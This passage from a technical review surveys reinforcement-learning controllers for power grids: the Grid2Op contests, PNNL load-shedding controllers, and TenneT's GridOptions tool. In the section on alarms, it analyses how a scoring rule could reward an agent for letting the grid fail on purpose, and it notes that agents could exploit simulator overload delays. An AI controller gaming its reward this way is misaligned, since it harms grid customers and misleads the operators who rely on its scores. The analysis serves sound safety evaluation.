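The outcome of Jiangsu's closed-loop pilot is hard to establish. The East China paper cites a 2021 Chinese journal article whose title mentions a field demonstration of Grid Mind, so some kind of trial probably took place. But Shi, who had worked on Grid Mind from the start, wrote with colleagues in 2024 that practical deployment of such controllers was still "nascent".

Some of the later work moved to settings where mistakes do less harm. In Zhejiang, the province south of Jiangsu, Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained agents to adjust line flows in planning studies, where a bad answer wastes some of an engineer's time. The studies covered normal conditions and contingencies. *Voltage Control Strategy for Distribution Area Microgrids* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which has several authors from State Grid's Jiangsu company, applies deep reinforcement learning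 to voltage control in small local grids.

Chinese grid companies have also announced larger AI projects for other purposes. CCPIT's *State Grid Shanghai project wins big at World AI Conference* (2025) describes an energy management system for Shanghai built on a large AI model. Shein's *China Southern Power Grid unveils AI to plan grids in 10 minutes* (2026) reports on an agent that drafts plans for distribution networks. Neither announcement is evidence that a learned policy now sets voltages on a Chinese transmission grid, but one could be in use, since a utility can run a controller for years without publishing its record.

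## The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Much more is public about the controllers in Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests that the French transmission operator RTE began in 2019. Entrants submit the code of a controller, called an agent, and the organisers run it on secret simulated scenarios. Winners of the first contest had to publish their code to collect the prize. The task is also harder than choosing voltage setpoints for one snapshot, because an agent has to keep a grid running for days or weeks and each switching action affects what it can do next.

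### How a scenario runs and ends

The first contest used a standard test grid with 14 substations. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the grid had grown from 20 lines to 59 by 2020. All contests since then have run on Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, which calculates power flows every five minutes of simulated time.

As in RL2Grid, which also runs on Grid2Op, the agent observes the state of the whole grid at each step. It can open or close a line, or move equipment between a substation's two busbars, the conductors to which all its equipment connects. Moving equipment can split the substation electrically in two and redirect the flows around it. From late 2020, agents could also change power stations' output. An agent can normally reconfigure only one substation per step and must then wait before changing it again. Before acting,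 it can simulate an action's effect on the current grid, but it has no advance information about which line will fail next.

A line that stays overloaded for about 10 or 15 minutes disconnects automatically. The scenario ends in "game over" if any customer loses supply. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* points out that these rules amount to N-0. Under N-0, the grid must work in its current state but doesn't have to withstand the loss of another component.

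Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, describe the first contest's score. At each step it was in effect

$$\sum_l \max(0,\;1-\rho_l^2),$$

where $\rho_l$ is the current on line $l$ divided by its limit. A game over reduced the score for the whole scenario to zero. Taken literally, the formula gives a disconnected line a full point, because the line carries nothing, and gives no points to a line at 101% or at 150%. An agent could therefore gain by opening a line if the extra loading elsewhere cost it less than it gained. The contest's code may have treated disconnected lines separately, as the reward in RL2Grid does by giving each one a fixed penalty.

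RTE left outages out of the first contest because most of them would have made the small grid impossible to run. Two corridors connect the grid's two halves, and RTE set tight limits mainly on the western one, so agents always had another route for the power. An agent could have done well by pursuing something close to the corridor proxy in the two-path example. Switching could still overload other lines, but no scenario included the outage that would have shown the proxy to be the wrong objective.

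The 2020 score was easier to interpret. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that did nothing, and 80 for finishing the scenario. The last 20 points were for cutting operating costs, but nobody earned any, so in practice the score measured how long agents avoided a blackout.

### An opponent that disconnects lines

The robustness track of the late 2020 contest tested agents against an opponent on 24 separate weeks. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the opponent's design. Once a day, at a random time, the opponent disconnected one of ten lines for four hours. The probability of choosing line $i$ was proportional to $\rho_i/\alpha_i$, the line's current loading divided by its average loading. This favoured lines that were busier than usual but spread the attacks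 fairly evenly over the ten.

Entrants could train against the same opponent. RTE let it attack only lines that had been out for planned maintenance in training, so that agents would already have dealt with their loss. It never attacked the other 49 lines. Omnes and colleagues considered training an opponent to do as much damage as possible, but they would have needed a range of reliable agents to train it against. They define the ideal opponent as one that minimises the agent's reward, so unlike an adversary that maximises regret, it could favour outages that no agent could survive.

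They compared four contest agents and a simple baseline with and without the opponent.

| Agent | Opponent available in training | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, first place | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei, second place | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| State Grid, third place | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Baidu, from the previous contest | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Baseline that only reconnects lines | Not trained | 25.75 | 10.76 |

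The older Baidu agent lost two-thirds of its score, although its own contest had included planned maintenance. Losing a line without notice seems to have been a different problem from losing it on schedule. But this is only one agent, and some of the gap may exist because its contest allowed only switching, while the newer agents could also change generation.

Omnes and colleagues then tested something closer to the N-1 rule. They ran the agents without an opponent, simulated the loss of each of the ten lines at every step and checked for overloads, giving the most weight to the worst cases. Baidu's new agent was clearly the best prepared. Huawei's agent did hardly better than the baseline that only reconnects lines, although it had scored almost five times as much against the opponent. Omnes and colleagues suspect the agent relied on correcting problems after a line was lost. That works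 in a simulator that allows ten minutes for a correction, but on a real grid the next line may trip within seconds. The contest score was therefore a proxy for what an operator wants, and the N-1 calculation was a good way to find agents that did well only on the proxy.

Baidu's agent also had unexpected weaknesses. In one December scenario, the opponent cut a very-high-voltage line at 6 a.m. while demand was rising. Only Baidu's agent survived, by taking 20 actions in four hours, some of them in combinations too long for human operators to study easily. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), it failed after a later attack that a human could probably have handled. Grid operators therefore can't assume that a controller that handles the hardest outages will also handle easier ones.

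There were nine weeks out of the 24 that no agent finished. Marot and colleagues believe that some of these were nearly impossible without other measures, such as disconnecting customers. But nobody calculated the best possible result, so the agents' regret is unknown.

A second track tested agents on unfamiliar generation mixes instead of outages, on a grid with 118 substations. The agents trained on mixes with 10% to 30% renewables. In the tests, at least one agent finished every scenario with 17% or 22% renewables, and all seven unfinished scenarios had 27% or 32%. Only 32% lies outside the training range. Marot and colleagues judged three of the seven impossible because they began with too many overloads. The agents may have struggled because more renewables made the grid harder to run, not because the mix was new to them.

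### Who chooses the action

Teams in these contests rarely use reinforcement learning to make the final decision, although it gets most of the attention. In both 2020 tracks, all of the top ten teams simulated candidate actions before choosing one. They also wrote rules such as "do nothing if no line is near its limit" and "reconnect a line as soon as the rules allow".

Baidu's agent, which won both tracks, combines a neural network with simulation and a rule. Engineers cut more than 70,000 possible switching actions to 1,000. The network, trained to keep the grid running as long as possible, gives each of these a probability. The agent simulates the most probable ones and carries out the one with the lowest risk, which it calculates from the line loadings. When the grid is safe, the rule returns the substations to their original configuration.

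How much the neural network adds varies. Huawei's team had a rule-based agent that scored 40 to 45. A network that imitated it scored 40, and the final version, improved by reinforcement learning, scored close to 50. In the other track, an agent that simulated a list of 200 actions came second without any learning. The teams in second and third place in 2022 also used no learning. The second-placed team had tried reinforcement learning, but it did not improve their results.

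Simple rules can help a learned controller keep the grid running much longer. Marchesini and colleagues added one that makes the controller do nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. On the 14-substation grid, the average survival of one standard algorithm rose from 7% of the month to 86%, and that of another from 74% to 99%.

So a contest score measures a combination of objectives, and engineers wrote the one used to choose between candidate actions. Suppose the network in the two-path example has learned to protect only the corridor and prefers the 950/550 split. The simulation shows the overload on the other circuit, and the agent rejects the split if the network has also proposed cutting the transfer. The agent then passes the test even though its network has the wrong objective.

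But if the network proposes only transformer settings, the simulation can only pick the least bad of them. Cutting the list to 1,000 actions carries a similar risk, because an action that helps only in outages missing from training will probably be dropped, and the simulation will then never test it. An operator should test the complete agent but also record the network's every first choice. If the agent often replaces that choice after simulating it for one type of outage, the network may have learned a proxy that the final score doesn't reveal.

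The look-ahead also has an advantage in the contests that it wouldn't have in service, because it uses the same grid model as the test. If the model used in service had an error like the one in the transformer models before the 2011 Southwest blackout, an action that should be rejected could pass the simulation.

### Agents that warn before they fail

RTE expects its operators to remain in charge of the grid for the foreseeable future. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) therefore says that an agent should tell them when it can't handle a situation. In the 2021 contest, agents could raise an alarm and indicate in which of three areas they expected trouble. The alarm score counted for 30% of the total.

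An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. To stop agents from raising alarms constantly, each one used up a unit of the operator's "attention". An agent could hold at most three units and regained 1.5 a day. A week without a blackout earned 100 alarm points, and a blackout without a valid alarm cost 200. For a valid alarm $t$ minutes ahead, the published results fit

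$$100\,F\left[1-\left(\frac{t-35}{25}\right)^2\right],$$

where $F$ is 1 for the right area and about 0.67 for a wrong one. (The formula in the paper lacks the square, but the scores of the two best agents match only with it.)

Each of those two agents got through 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Judging from their scores, only one of the nine warnings named the right area. In six of the seven failures without a valid warning, the agent's alarm came ten minutes before the blackout, too late to count. Many of these failures followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line, which an agent can't predict. It would have to warn earlier, when the grid could no longer survive such a loss. Control rooms already use N-1 calculations to detect this.

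The opponent attacked the same ten lines as in 2020, one at a time, and only the times and durations of the attacks were less predictable. The competition therefore did not test the alarms on outages of other lines, where an operator would need them most.

Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on their own agents. A rule based on current overloads gave useful warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for one that chose its actions by simulation. Adding simulated line losses to the rule raised these figures to 21 and 13. A grid failure is easier to predict when no agent is acting to prevent it, so a more capable agent may need a better alarm.

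The winning agent searched up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm if no sequence relieved the overloads. The alarm therefore didn't directly measure the agent's confidence, which is an advantage when a controller has a proxy objective. In the two-path example, the simulated overload on the weakened path would trigger the alarm even if the neural network had learned to ignore that path. An alarm based on the controller's estimate of future reward might not go off, because that estimate can also reflect a proxy, as the critic's did in CoinRun.

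The alarm score created an incentive to fail on purpose. If an agent raised an alarm in the right area 30 minutes ago and the grid is close to collapse, it earns 96 alarm points by letting the grid fail now, but loses 200 if it holds on for another 40 minutes and then fails without a new alarm. After weighting, the difference is almost 90 points, usually far more than the extra 40 minutes are worth. Marot and colleagues looked for deliberate failures in the scenarios where the two best agents failed and saw no sign of them. That is reassuring about those two agents, but both relied heavily on hand-written alarm rules, and neither seems to have learned its switching by maximising the combined score. An agent trained on that score would have more opportunity to learn to fail deliberately.

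### Survival rates with and without an opponent

The 2025 survey has the clearest comparison of outages that agents had trained on with outages new to them. Its experiments used the 14-substation grid, scenarios lasting about a month, and agents trained with or without an opponent.

| Agent | Opponent in training | Opponent in test | Share of month survived | Steps with an overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
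| Standard | No | No | 87.3% | 0.008% |
| Standard | No | Yes | 4.7% | 0.638% |
| Standard | Yes | No | 57.9% | 0.041% |
| Standard | Yes | Yes | 5.7% | 0.683% |
| Best settings | No | No | 96.9% | 0.013% |
| Best settings | Yes | Yes | 8.6% | 1.294% |

Training against the opponent raised survival against it by one percentage point but lowered survival in quiet operation by 29 points. Even the best agent lasted about two and a half days of the month against an opponent it had trained with, and it had more overloads than the standard agent. The agents had already faced these outages in training, so novelty can't explain the failures. Mostly, either the agents lacked the skill to handle the outages or the outages were too severe for any controller.

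Both explanations probably apply. Other researchers had found that losing certain lines makes this grid almost impossible to run, and *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* recommends repeating the tests with a more balanced opponent. But a greedy agent, which simulates the available actions and takes the one with the best immediate result, did better than the trained agents, so some of the failures were avoidable.

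RL2Grid's results decline similarly. With hand-written rules, the best agent survived 99% of the month on the 14-substation grid, where lines went out only for planned maintenance. With an opponent, the best figures were 29% on 36 substations and 28% on 118. Grid size also matters, since the best agent on 118 substations reached only 19% with maintenance alone. These figures are averages at the end of training, in the training environments, so they don't measure performance on a new kind of outage. The agents with rules also had less training, because their calculations took longer and every run stopped after 48 hours.

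Marchesini and colleagues also trained agents with an explicit limit on overloads. On the smallest grid, these agents broke the limit more severely than agents trained without it, perhaps because the added penalties made it harder to learn anything useful. Operators therefore can't assume that a controller trained with a limit will stay within it, and may need a separate check on each action.

Real grids often divide control among several centres, none of which monitors the whole grid. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which separate agents control substations and generators, some with only partial information. Current methods struggled on this benchmark too.

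The best recent result comes from Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*. Their agent, inspired by the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses up to 250 simulations to search through sequences of actions whenever a line comes close to its limit. It survived 98.43% of the month on the 14-substation grid, compared with 91.80% for their version of the survey's best agent. The 98.43% is an average of the best point reached in each of four runs, so it slightly overstates the agent's performance. Zetto and colleagues say they tested on scenarios held back from training, though they label them training scenarios in one table. They mention no opponent, so the result is evidence of how the agent handles new patterns of generation and demand, not sudden outages.

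Zetto and colleagues compared several rewards. The simplest, which gave 1 for every step the grid survived and 0 for a game over or an illegal action, worked best. An agent trained this way isn't penalized for overloading a line as long as the grid survives. They don't report how often their agent did so, and an operator would want to know before relying much on the survival rate.

The simplest input, each line's flow as a fraction of its limit, was also the best. Unlike the Jiangsu controller, an agent with this input can respond when an operator lowers a line's limit, because the fraction rises even if the flow doesn't change.

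### What Grid2Op leaves out

Marchesini and colleagues, some of whom work for grid operators, list what the simulator would need before anyone could use it to prepare a controller for service. Its largest test grid has 118 substations, while real transmission grids can have thousands of buses. Its generation and demand data are realistic but synthetic. To reflect the N-1 rule, a benchmark should test the loss of each component, or use an adversary tailored to the agent, instead of drawing outages at random.

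The agents can also switch more freely than operators can. On a real grid, not every piece of equipment can connect to every busbar, and engineers disagree about how often operators can switch it without wearing it out. The model of phase-shifting transformers is also too crude, which would matter for a controller like the one in the two-path example.

Grid2Op handles voltage control and the balance between generation and demand, so an agent's score contains no evidence about how the agent would act in a voltage emergency like the one in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Grid2Op also calculates steady flows every five minutes, so it can't reproduce generators tripping within seconds, as they did in San Diego in 2011.

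Grid2Op does model overloads, but its generous timing creates a more subtle problem. In RL2Grid, a line disconnects only after more than two steps of overload, so an agent has about ten minutes to act. Marchesini and colleagues note that operators try to prevent overheating at all costs and don't treat disconnections as routine. Relays can also act much faster, as in 2011, when those on the Coachella Valley transformers acted within 40 seconds.

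An agent could learn to use those ten minutes, for instance by leaving a line overloaded for two steps while it waits for demand to fall. In training, an agent that learns "never leave a line overloaded for more than two steps" earns the same survival reward as one that learns "keep every line within its limit". Engineers can tell which rule an agent learned by shortening the delay in the simulator, without retraining the agent, and counting how many more lines trip. They could also keep the delay unchanged and look for overloads that the agent could have relieved one step earlier.

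## Learned emergency load shedding

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) trained controllers for a voltage emergency that can be over within seconds, using more detailed simulators than Grid2Op. The controllers disconnect customers after a short circuit so that the voltage can recover. Grid companies already have relays that do this by fixed rules, so the learned controllers can be compared with them on the same task.

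### Stalled motors and fixed thresholds

A short circuit pulls down the voltage around it until protection equipment clears the fault, typically within about a tenth of a second. The voltage then normally recovers at once. But the motors in home air conditioners can stall during the dip, and a stalled motor draws several times its normal current. If many stall together, they hold the voltage down for several seconds after the fault is cleared. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many US utilities have had such events and that concern is growing as air conditioning spreads.

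The usual remedy is undervoltage load shedding. A relay at a substation might disconnect 20% of the load if the voltage stays below 0.80 of nominal for half a second, and another 20% if it stays below 0.90 for 1.5 seconds. These relays act quickly without communication links. But each responds only to the voltage at its own substation, so several substations may disconnect customers when disconnecting load at one would have been enough.

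A central controller could coordinate load shedding across several substations, but it might also need more scrutiny. The older definition of special protection schemes excludes only *simple* load shedding triggered by low voltage, and a trained network that decides for several substations at once is hard to call simple.

### The price of disconnecting customers

Huang and colleagues trained their controller on a standard model with 39 buses. The controller could shed load at three of them, where air-conditioner motors made up half the load. Every 0.1 seconds it received voltages and the share of load still connected, then chose whether to disconnect another 20% of the original load at each of these buses.

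They took their objective from a planning standard, which requires the voltage to return to 0.80 within 0.33 seconds of the fault clearing, to 0.90 within 0.5 seconds and to 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. The reward at each step was

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1000 & \text{if any } V_i<0.95 \text{ more than 4 s after clearing,}\\[4pt] 260\sum_i \min(V_i-L_t,\,0)-150\sum_j \Delta P_j-3u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

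Here $V_i$ is the voltage at bus $i$, and $L_t$ is the limit at time $t$, which rises from 0.7 to 0.95 in line with the standard. $\Delta P_j$ is the load disconnected at bus $j$ in that step. The last term is a small penalty for invalid actions, such as trying to disconnect load at a bus that has none left.

Suppose the voltage at one bus stays at 0.90 when the limit is 0.95. The penalty is 260 × 0.05 = 13 points per step. Huang and colleagues don't specify how much load counts as 1 in $\Delta P$. If it is 100 MW, a common convention, the penalty for disconnecting 40 MW is 150 × 0.4 = 60 points, so the controller scores higher by disconnecting 40 MW if this removes the shortfall for at least five steps, or half a second. If 1 instead means the whole load at the bus, the penalty for a 20% cut is 30 points, and the controller scores higher if the cut removes the shortfall for at least three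 steps.

With a smaller shortfall, the two penalties are much closer. A voltage of 0.94 incurs a penalty of 2.6 points per step, or 65 points over the 2.5 seconds before the large penalty begins. Under the 100 MW convention, the controller is penalized almost equally for disconnecting 40 MW of customers and for leaving the voltage slightly low for the whole period.

After four seconds, one more step with the voltage below 0.95 carries the same penalty as disconnecting 667 MW. But the −1000 penalty replaces the other terms, so it is the same at a voltage of 0.60 as at 0.94, and disconnecting more customers doesn't increase it. In a case that the controller can't save, the reward therefore gives it no incentive to limit the damage from then on.

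These weights amount to a policy decision about how much an outage matters, but the engineers chose them by tuning. They found rough ranges by applying random actions in the simulator, tried several combinations and kept the one that performed best. An operator would have to decide how many customers it is willing to disconnect for a faster recovery, then check that the weights reflect that decision.

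The reward also omits some of what an operator wants. It has no upper voltage limit, so a voltage of 1.15 per unit incurs no more penalty than 1.00. Disconnecting load raises voltage, which was already too high in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The penalty per megawatt disconnected is also the same at every bus, even one that supplies a hospital.

### Results against relays and predictive control

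In training, the short circuits occurred at one of three buses and lasted 0.05 or 0.08 seconds, and some episodes had no fault. Huang and colleagues then tested the controller on 960 cases that combined 30 fault locations, four durations, four load levels and two sets of motor characteristics. Only 48 of these cases used both a location and a duration from training, and none used a load level from training.

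Load shedding was necessary in 462 of the cases, and the learned controller earned a higher reward than the relays in 92% of those 462. In one example, with load 20% above normal, the relays disconnected 120 MW more than the learned controller at one bus and about 15 MW more at another. The voltage still hadn't recovered three seconds after the fault under the relays, but it met the standard under the learned controller.

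A more sophisticated alternative is model predictive control, which uses a model of the grid to calculate the best cuts over the next few seconds. The learned controller did better in 57% of 229 cases when the predictive controller's motor model was accurate, and in 91% of 233 cases when the motors' stalling characteristics differed from the model by 10%. Huang and colleagues credit this to their controller being "model-free". It runs without a model, but it was trained entirely in a simulator, so a larger error in the simulator could make it perform badly too. Predictive control was also far too slow to use, taking 24 seconds of calculation for an eight-second event, compared with 0.13 seconds for the learned controller.

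All these comparisons use the reward that the learned controller, unlike the relays, was trained to maximise. A higher reward can mean that the controller met the voltage standard or only that it missed it by less. The published weights also don't fully explain the scores. In the example above, the learned controller beat predictive control by 277 points, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to its disconnecting about 41 MW less. At 150 points per 100 MW, that accounts for only 61 points, so a reviewer would need the code as well as the formula.

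The comparison also leaves out the 498 cases in which no load shedding was necessary. An operator would want to know how often the controller disconnected customers in those cases, since under North America's approval standard, acting without need is as serious as failing to act. In the same paper, Huang and colleagues did check this for another controller, which slows generators by switching on a large resistor, and found that it took no action under normal conditions.

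### A safety term that weakens when the voltage falls

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, tried to make the learned controller respect the voltage limits more strictly. They used the same 39-bus grid with longer faults and subtracted a "barrier" from the reward, a penalty that grows without bound as the voltage approaches the limit:

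$$B_t=\sum_i \frac{1}{(V_i-L_t)^2}.$$

Because the difference is squared, the penalty is the same at equal distances above and below the limit. With a limit of 0.95, it is 10,000 at both 0.96 and 0.94, but 25 at 0.75. The barrier therefore penalises a deep voltage collapse much less than a slight shortfall, and on its own it would reward a controller for letting a low voltage fall further.

The original reward still penalises low voltage, so the combined effect depends on the barrier's weight, which Vu and colleagues don't give. They argue that a controller with this reward will almost surely never cross the limit, because the reward at the limit would be infinitely bad. But the limit jumps from 0.90 to 0.95 at 1.5 seconds after the fault, so a voltage of 0.92 can go from above the limit to below it without ever touching either value.

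In the published simulations the flaw did no visible harm. After a fault at bus 4, the new controller brought all four monitored voltages back in time, while the version without a barrier was too slow for three of them. The new controller also did better after a fault at bus 7 that wasn't in training. The flaw is a misspecified reward, which anyone could find by putting a few voltages into the formula before training. A good result on two faults could easily have persuaded a reviewer to skip that check.

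### Adapting the controller every hour

A controller trained on one set of grid conditions may do badly when demand or the mix of motors changes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Meta Reinforcement Learning*, using a 300-bus grid where the controller could shed load at 46 buses. They gave the controller's neural network an extra input, a short list of numbers $c$, with no preassigned meanings, that represents the current grid conditions. Training alternates between searching for the $c$ that works best in each set of conditions and adjusting the network's weights with $c$ held fixed.

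About an hour before real time, when the forecast is better, the operator would freeze the weights and search only for a new $c$. The search took 14 minutes on a cluster with 1,152 processor cores. It used 102 simulated faults, because nobody can forecast where a fault will happen.

Huang and colleagues then ran 1,440 tests, with 40 faults for each of 36 combinations of power flow and motor characteristics. The adapted controller earned a higher reward than an ordinary one in 95% of the tests. In 88 tests, or 6%, it met the voltage standard but the ordinary controller did not. In the one case they describe in detail, the ordinary controller left 11 buses below the standard, and the adapted controller did about as well as predictive control.

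The 88 failures show that an ordinary controller can generalise badly even to more faults of a familiar kind. How well adaptation fixes this depends on the forecast, though. In these tests, demand and generation differed slightly from the conditions used for adaptation, but the motor characteristics were the same. Operators can forecast demand to within a few percent, but they know much less about how many air conditioners are running in a district and at what voltage those will stall.

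Adaptation also complicates approval, because the controller's behaviour can change every hour while its weights stay the same. The Reliability Coordinator would have to approve the search procedure and a permitted range for $c$ along with the network. Since $c$ is short, engineers could test many values across that range in advance, which they couldn't do for the weights. The operator could also test each new $c$ on a fixed set of faults and keep the previous $c$ if the new one failed any.

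### How new the held-out faults were

| Study | Faults in training | Faults in testing | What was new in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2019 | 3 buses, up to 0.08 s | 30 buses, 0.02 to 0.1 s | Location, duration, load level, motor characteristics |
| Vu and colleagues, 2021 | 3 buses, up to 0.28 s | 1 bus, 0.15 s | Location |
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | 9 buses, 0.05 or 0.08 s | 40 faults per condition, 0.05 to 0.2 s | Location, duration, power flow, motor characteristics |

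No test involved a new kind of event. Every fault was a short circuit, and in both 39-bus studies the faults cleared themselves and left the grid intact. On a real grid, relays usually clear a short circuit on a line by disconnecting the line, so the voltage has to recover on a weaker network. The 39-bus tests therefore include no N-1 outages, although they are much more varied than the Jiangsu test set.

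This could let the controller learn a proxy objective. Suppose that, for all three training faults, disconnecting load at bus 7 restored the voltage with the smallest cut. A controller could then learn "when the voltage is low, cut bus 7 first" instead of "restore the voltage with the smallest cut". The two rules would call for different cuts if a line outage made bus 18 the better choice. Engineers could test for this by removing each line in turn, repeating the faults, and comparing the controller's cuts with the smallest that would have worked. With three buses and cuts in steps of 20%, they could simulate all 216 possible final combinations, but 46 buses would give more than $10^{35}$, which is too many to simulate.

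A second useful test would start from a high voltage or a lightly loaded grid, where the reward doesn't penalise the overvoltage that a large cut can cause.

### How close HADREC came to a real grid

The early results led to HADREC, a three-year PNNL project with funding from the US Department of Energy. PNNL (2019) announced that, in a test environment, its algorithm could reduce the number of affected customers by 20 to 65% and shorten recovery by 16% on average. The Department of Energy's *CX-022412* (2019), an environmental review notice, describes the funded work as "information gathering and analysis efforts" towards a real-time control system.

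PNNL's final report on HADREC (2024) describes an evaluation using models and data from PacifiCorp, the utility that owns the Jim Bridger scheme. This clearly improves on using standard test grids, because a utility's model contains its own lines and loads. But the evaluation was still a simulation, and there is no clear public evidence that the controller has run on protection hardware or disconnected a real customer.

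The controller's role is also uncertain. PNNL (2021) presented HADREC as a decision-support tool that would replace a slow manual step in the control room, and the final report describes cutting response times from minutes to seconds. That is useful for emergencies that develop slowly, but it doesn't suit the stalled-motor problem, in which the voltage must return to 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. The 2019 paper suggests that operators could verify the controller's actions when necessary, but nobody can review decisions made every tenth of a second.

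*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists what control-room staff need before they will accept a new tool, including the ability to take manual control if it malfunctions or "fails to function in the desired manner". The second condition would cover a working controller with the wrong objective, which the malfunction tests for special protection schemes probably don't. Manual control is a safeguard in a slow emergency, but in a fast one operators can only intervene beforehand, by deciding when to arm the controller and how much load it may disconnect.

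### Learned settings inside readable logic

Engineers could instead keep the existing scheme and let a trained model choose only its settings. Public examples of machine-learned arming levels are hard to find, but PNNL's tool for recalculating the coefficients of the Jim Bridger scheme has this structure, regardless of how the coefficients are calculated.

Vittal and Wang (2022) describe a similar case from another part of the grid in *Machine Learning Based Preventive and Corrective Control to Prevent Cascading Failures Following Large Disturbances*. A generator's existing excitation system adjusts the machine to hold its voltage at a reference value. Vittal and Wang trained a network to change that value after a disturbance and left the excitation system to adjust the generator. In simulations on a 9-bus grid and a synthetic 2,000-bus model of Texas, voltages recovered quickly and smoothly,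 whereas they slowly declined with conventional control alone.

The Jim Bridger equation shows why this arrangement is easier to review. In the earlier example, 2,200 MW was flowing west and the arming level was 1,500 MW. If a trained model supplied that level and engineers restricted it to between 1,400 and 1,600 MW, the calculated amount to shed after a line trip would be between 600 and 800 MW. A reviewer can simulate both ends of that range without knowing anything about the model. The reviewer also knows that a level that is too low trips too much generation and one that is too high trips too little. If the line doesn't trip, the scheme does nothing, regardless of the level the model supplies.

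The 39-bus controller has no comparable structure. In the first 1.5 seconds alone, it could disconnect load at its three buses in about 120 billion sequences, and its design doesn't prevent any of them when there is no fault.

A learned setting can still rely on a proxy. A model trained on summer data might learn to set relays for stalled motors whenever demand is high, because high demand in that data came from air conditioning. On a cold winter evening, it would set them for air conditioners that aren't running. The permitted range limits the damage only if every value in it is acceptable in every grid state. If summer needs a setting that would be dangerous in winter, no single range works for both seasons, and the reviewer has to examine the model or write a separate range for each season.

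The operator also gives up some performance, because a relay with better thresholds still can't take account of what other substations are doing, and coordination was much of the reason for training a central controller. Researchers could use the same 462 cases to measure how much of the 92% advantage over fixed relays would remain against relays with learned settings.

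## Decision tools in use at TenneT and Swissgrid

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, already uses a learned model in its control room to predict how much energy it will need to balance the grid. Its Optimizer, which runs on logic that engineers wrote, then orders that energy without human approval. At TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, the GridOptions tool proposes switching plans for the next day, and operators choose whether to use them.

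These tools show how much automation TenneT and Swissgrid have accepted so far and on what evidence. Neither tool is a policy trained to choose actions, so neither shows that such a policy would be safe.

### How GridOptions finds switching plans

TenneT built the first version for part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where new solar parks are changing the flows. Operators can reconfigure nine substations there, for example by opening a busbar coupler, the switch that joins two busbars. A strategy specifies the configuration of all nine substations for every time step of the next day.

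*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a search program that uses no reinforcement learning or other trained model. The program first calculates the flows for every permitted configuration at every time step, both with everything in service and after each single outage, using a fast approximation that ignores voltage. It rejects configurations in which one outage would split the grid, and at each time step it keeps only those that stay within the limits. Among these, it prefers configurations that remain usable for many hours in a row.

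The program then looks for the sequence of configurations with the lowest total cost,

$$\sum_t\sum_k w_k\,c_k(\tau_{t-1},\tau_t),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the configuration at time $t$, each $c_k$ is a cost and $w_k$ is its weight. Two of the costs measure line loading, one with everything in service and one after a single loss. The other three measure how often the configuration changes, how many couplers are open and how much switching each change takes.

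There is no single correct set of weights. Suppose one configuration leaves a line at 95% of its limit all morning, and opening a coupler for four hours would bring it down to 80%. An operator who wants to minimize switching would leave the coupler closed, while one who expects the forecast to be wrong might open it. The program therefore draws many random sets of weights and finds the best sequences for each.

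This produces too many strategies for anyone to read, so the last step is a quality-diversity selection, which keeps the best strategies of each of several kinds. The program groups strategies by the substations they switch. From each group it takes the best strategy on each objective, the best on average and a few that change configuration least often. That usually leaves 20 to 30 strategies for a day.

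TenneT's usual grid simulator then recalculates these strategies with a full model and tests each one against single outages. Operators can compare the highest loading in each hour, look up the flows after any simulated outage, and open a diagram of the switches that would move.

TenneT's first deployment used a fixed shortlist of strategies instead of the full search, which took too long and would have overloaded the operators with new, unfamiliar strategies every day. The program tests the shortlist against each new day's forecast. Engineers update the list about once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple strategies often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%, but they left a detailed analysis of many congested days for a later article.

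GridOptions isn't trained, so it can't misgeneralize a goal. Its objective can still be misspecified, since the five quantities it minimizes don't include voltage or the grid's stability in the seconds after a fault. Viebahn and colleagues list both as possible additions. A reviewer can find such a gap by reading the list of quantities.

### A user study with all eight operators

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) studied all eight senior operators who use GridOptions. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks with the tool in the control room. Four completed every task without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a task.

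Three of the eight then worked through a few broader tasks while the researchers recorded them. They chose the data, looked for congested hours, checked which equipment was overloaded and compared strategies.

| Measure | Score (0 to 100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the 11 tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
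| Match with the use the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

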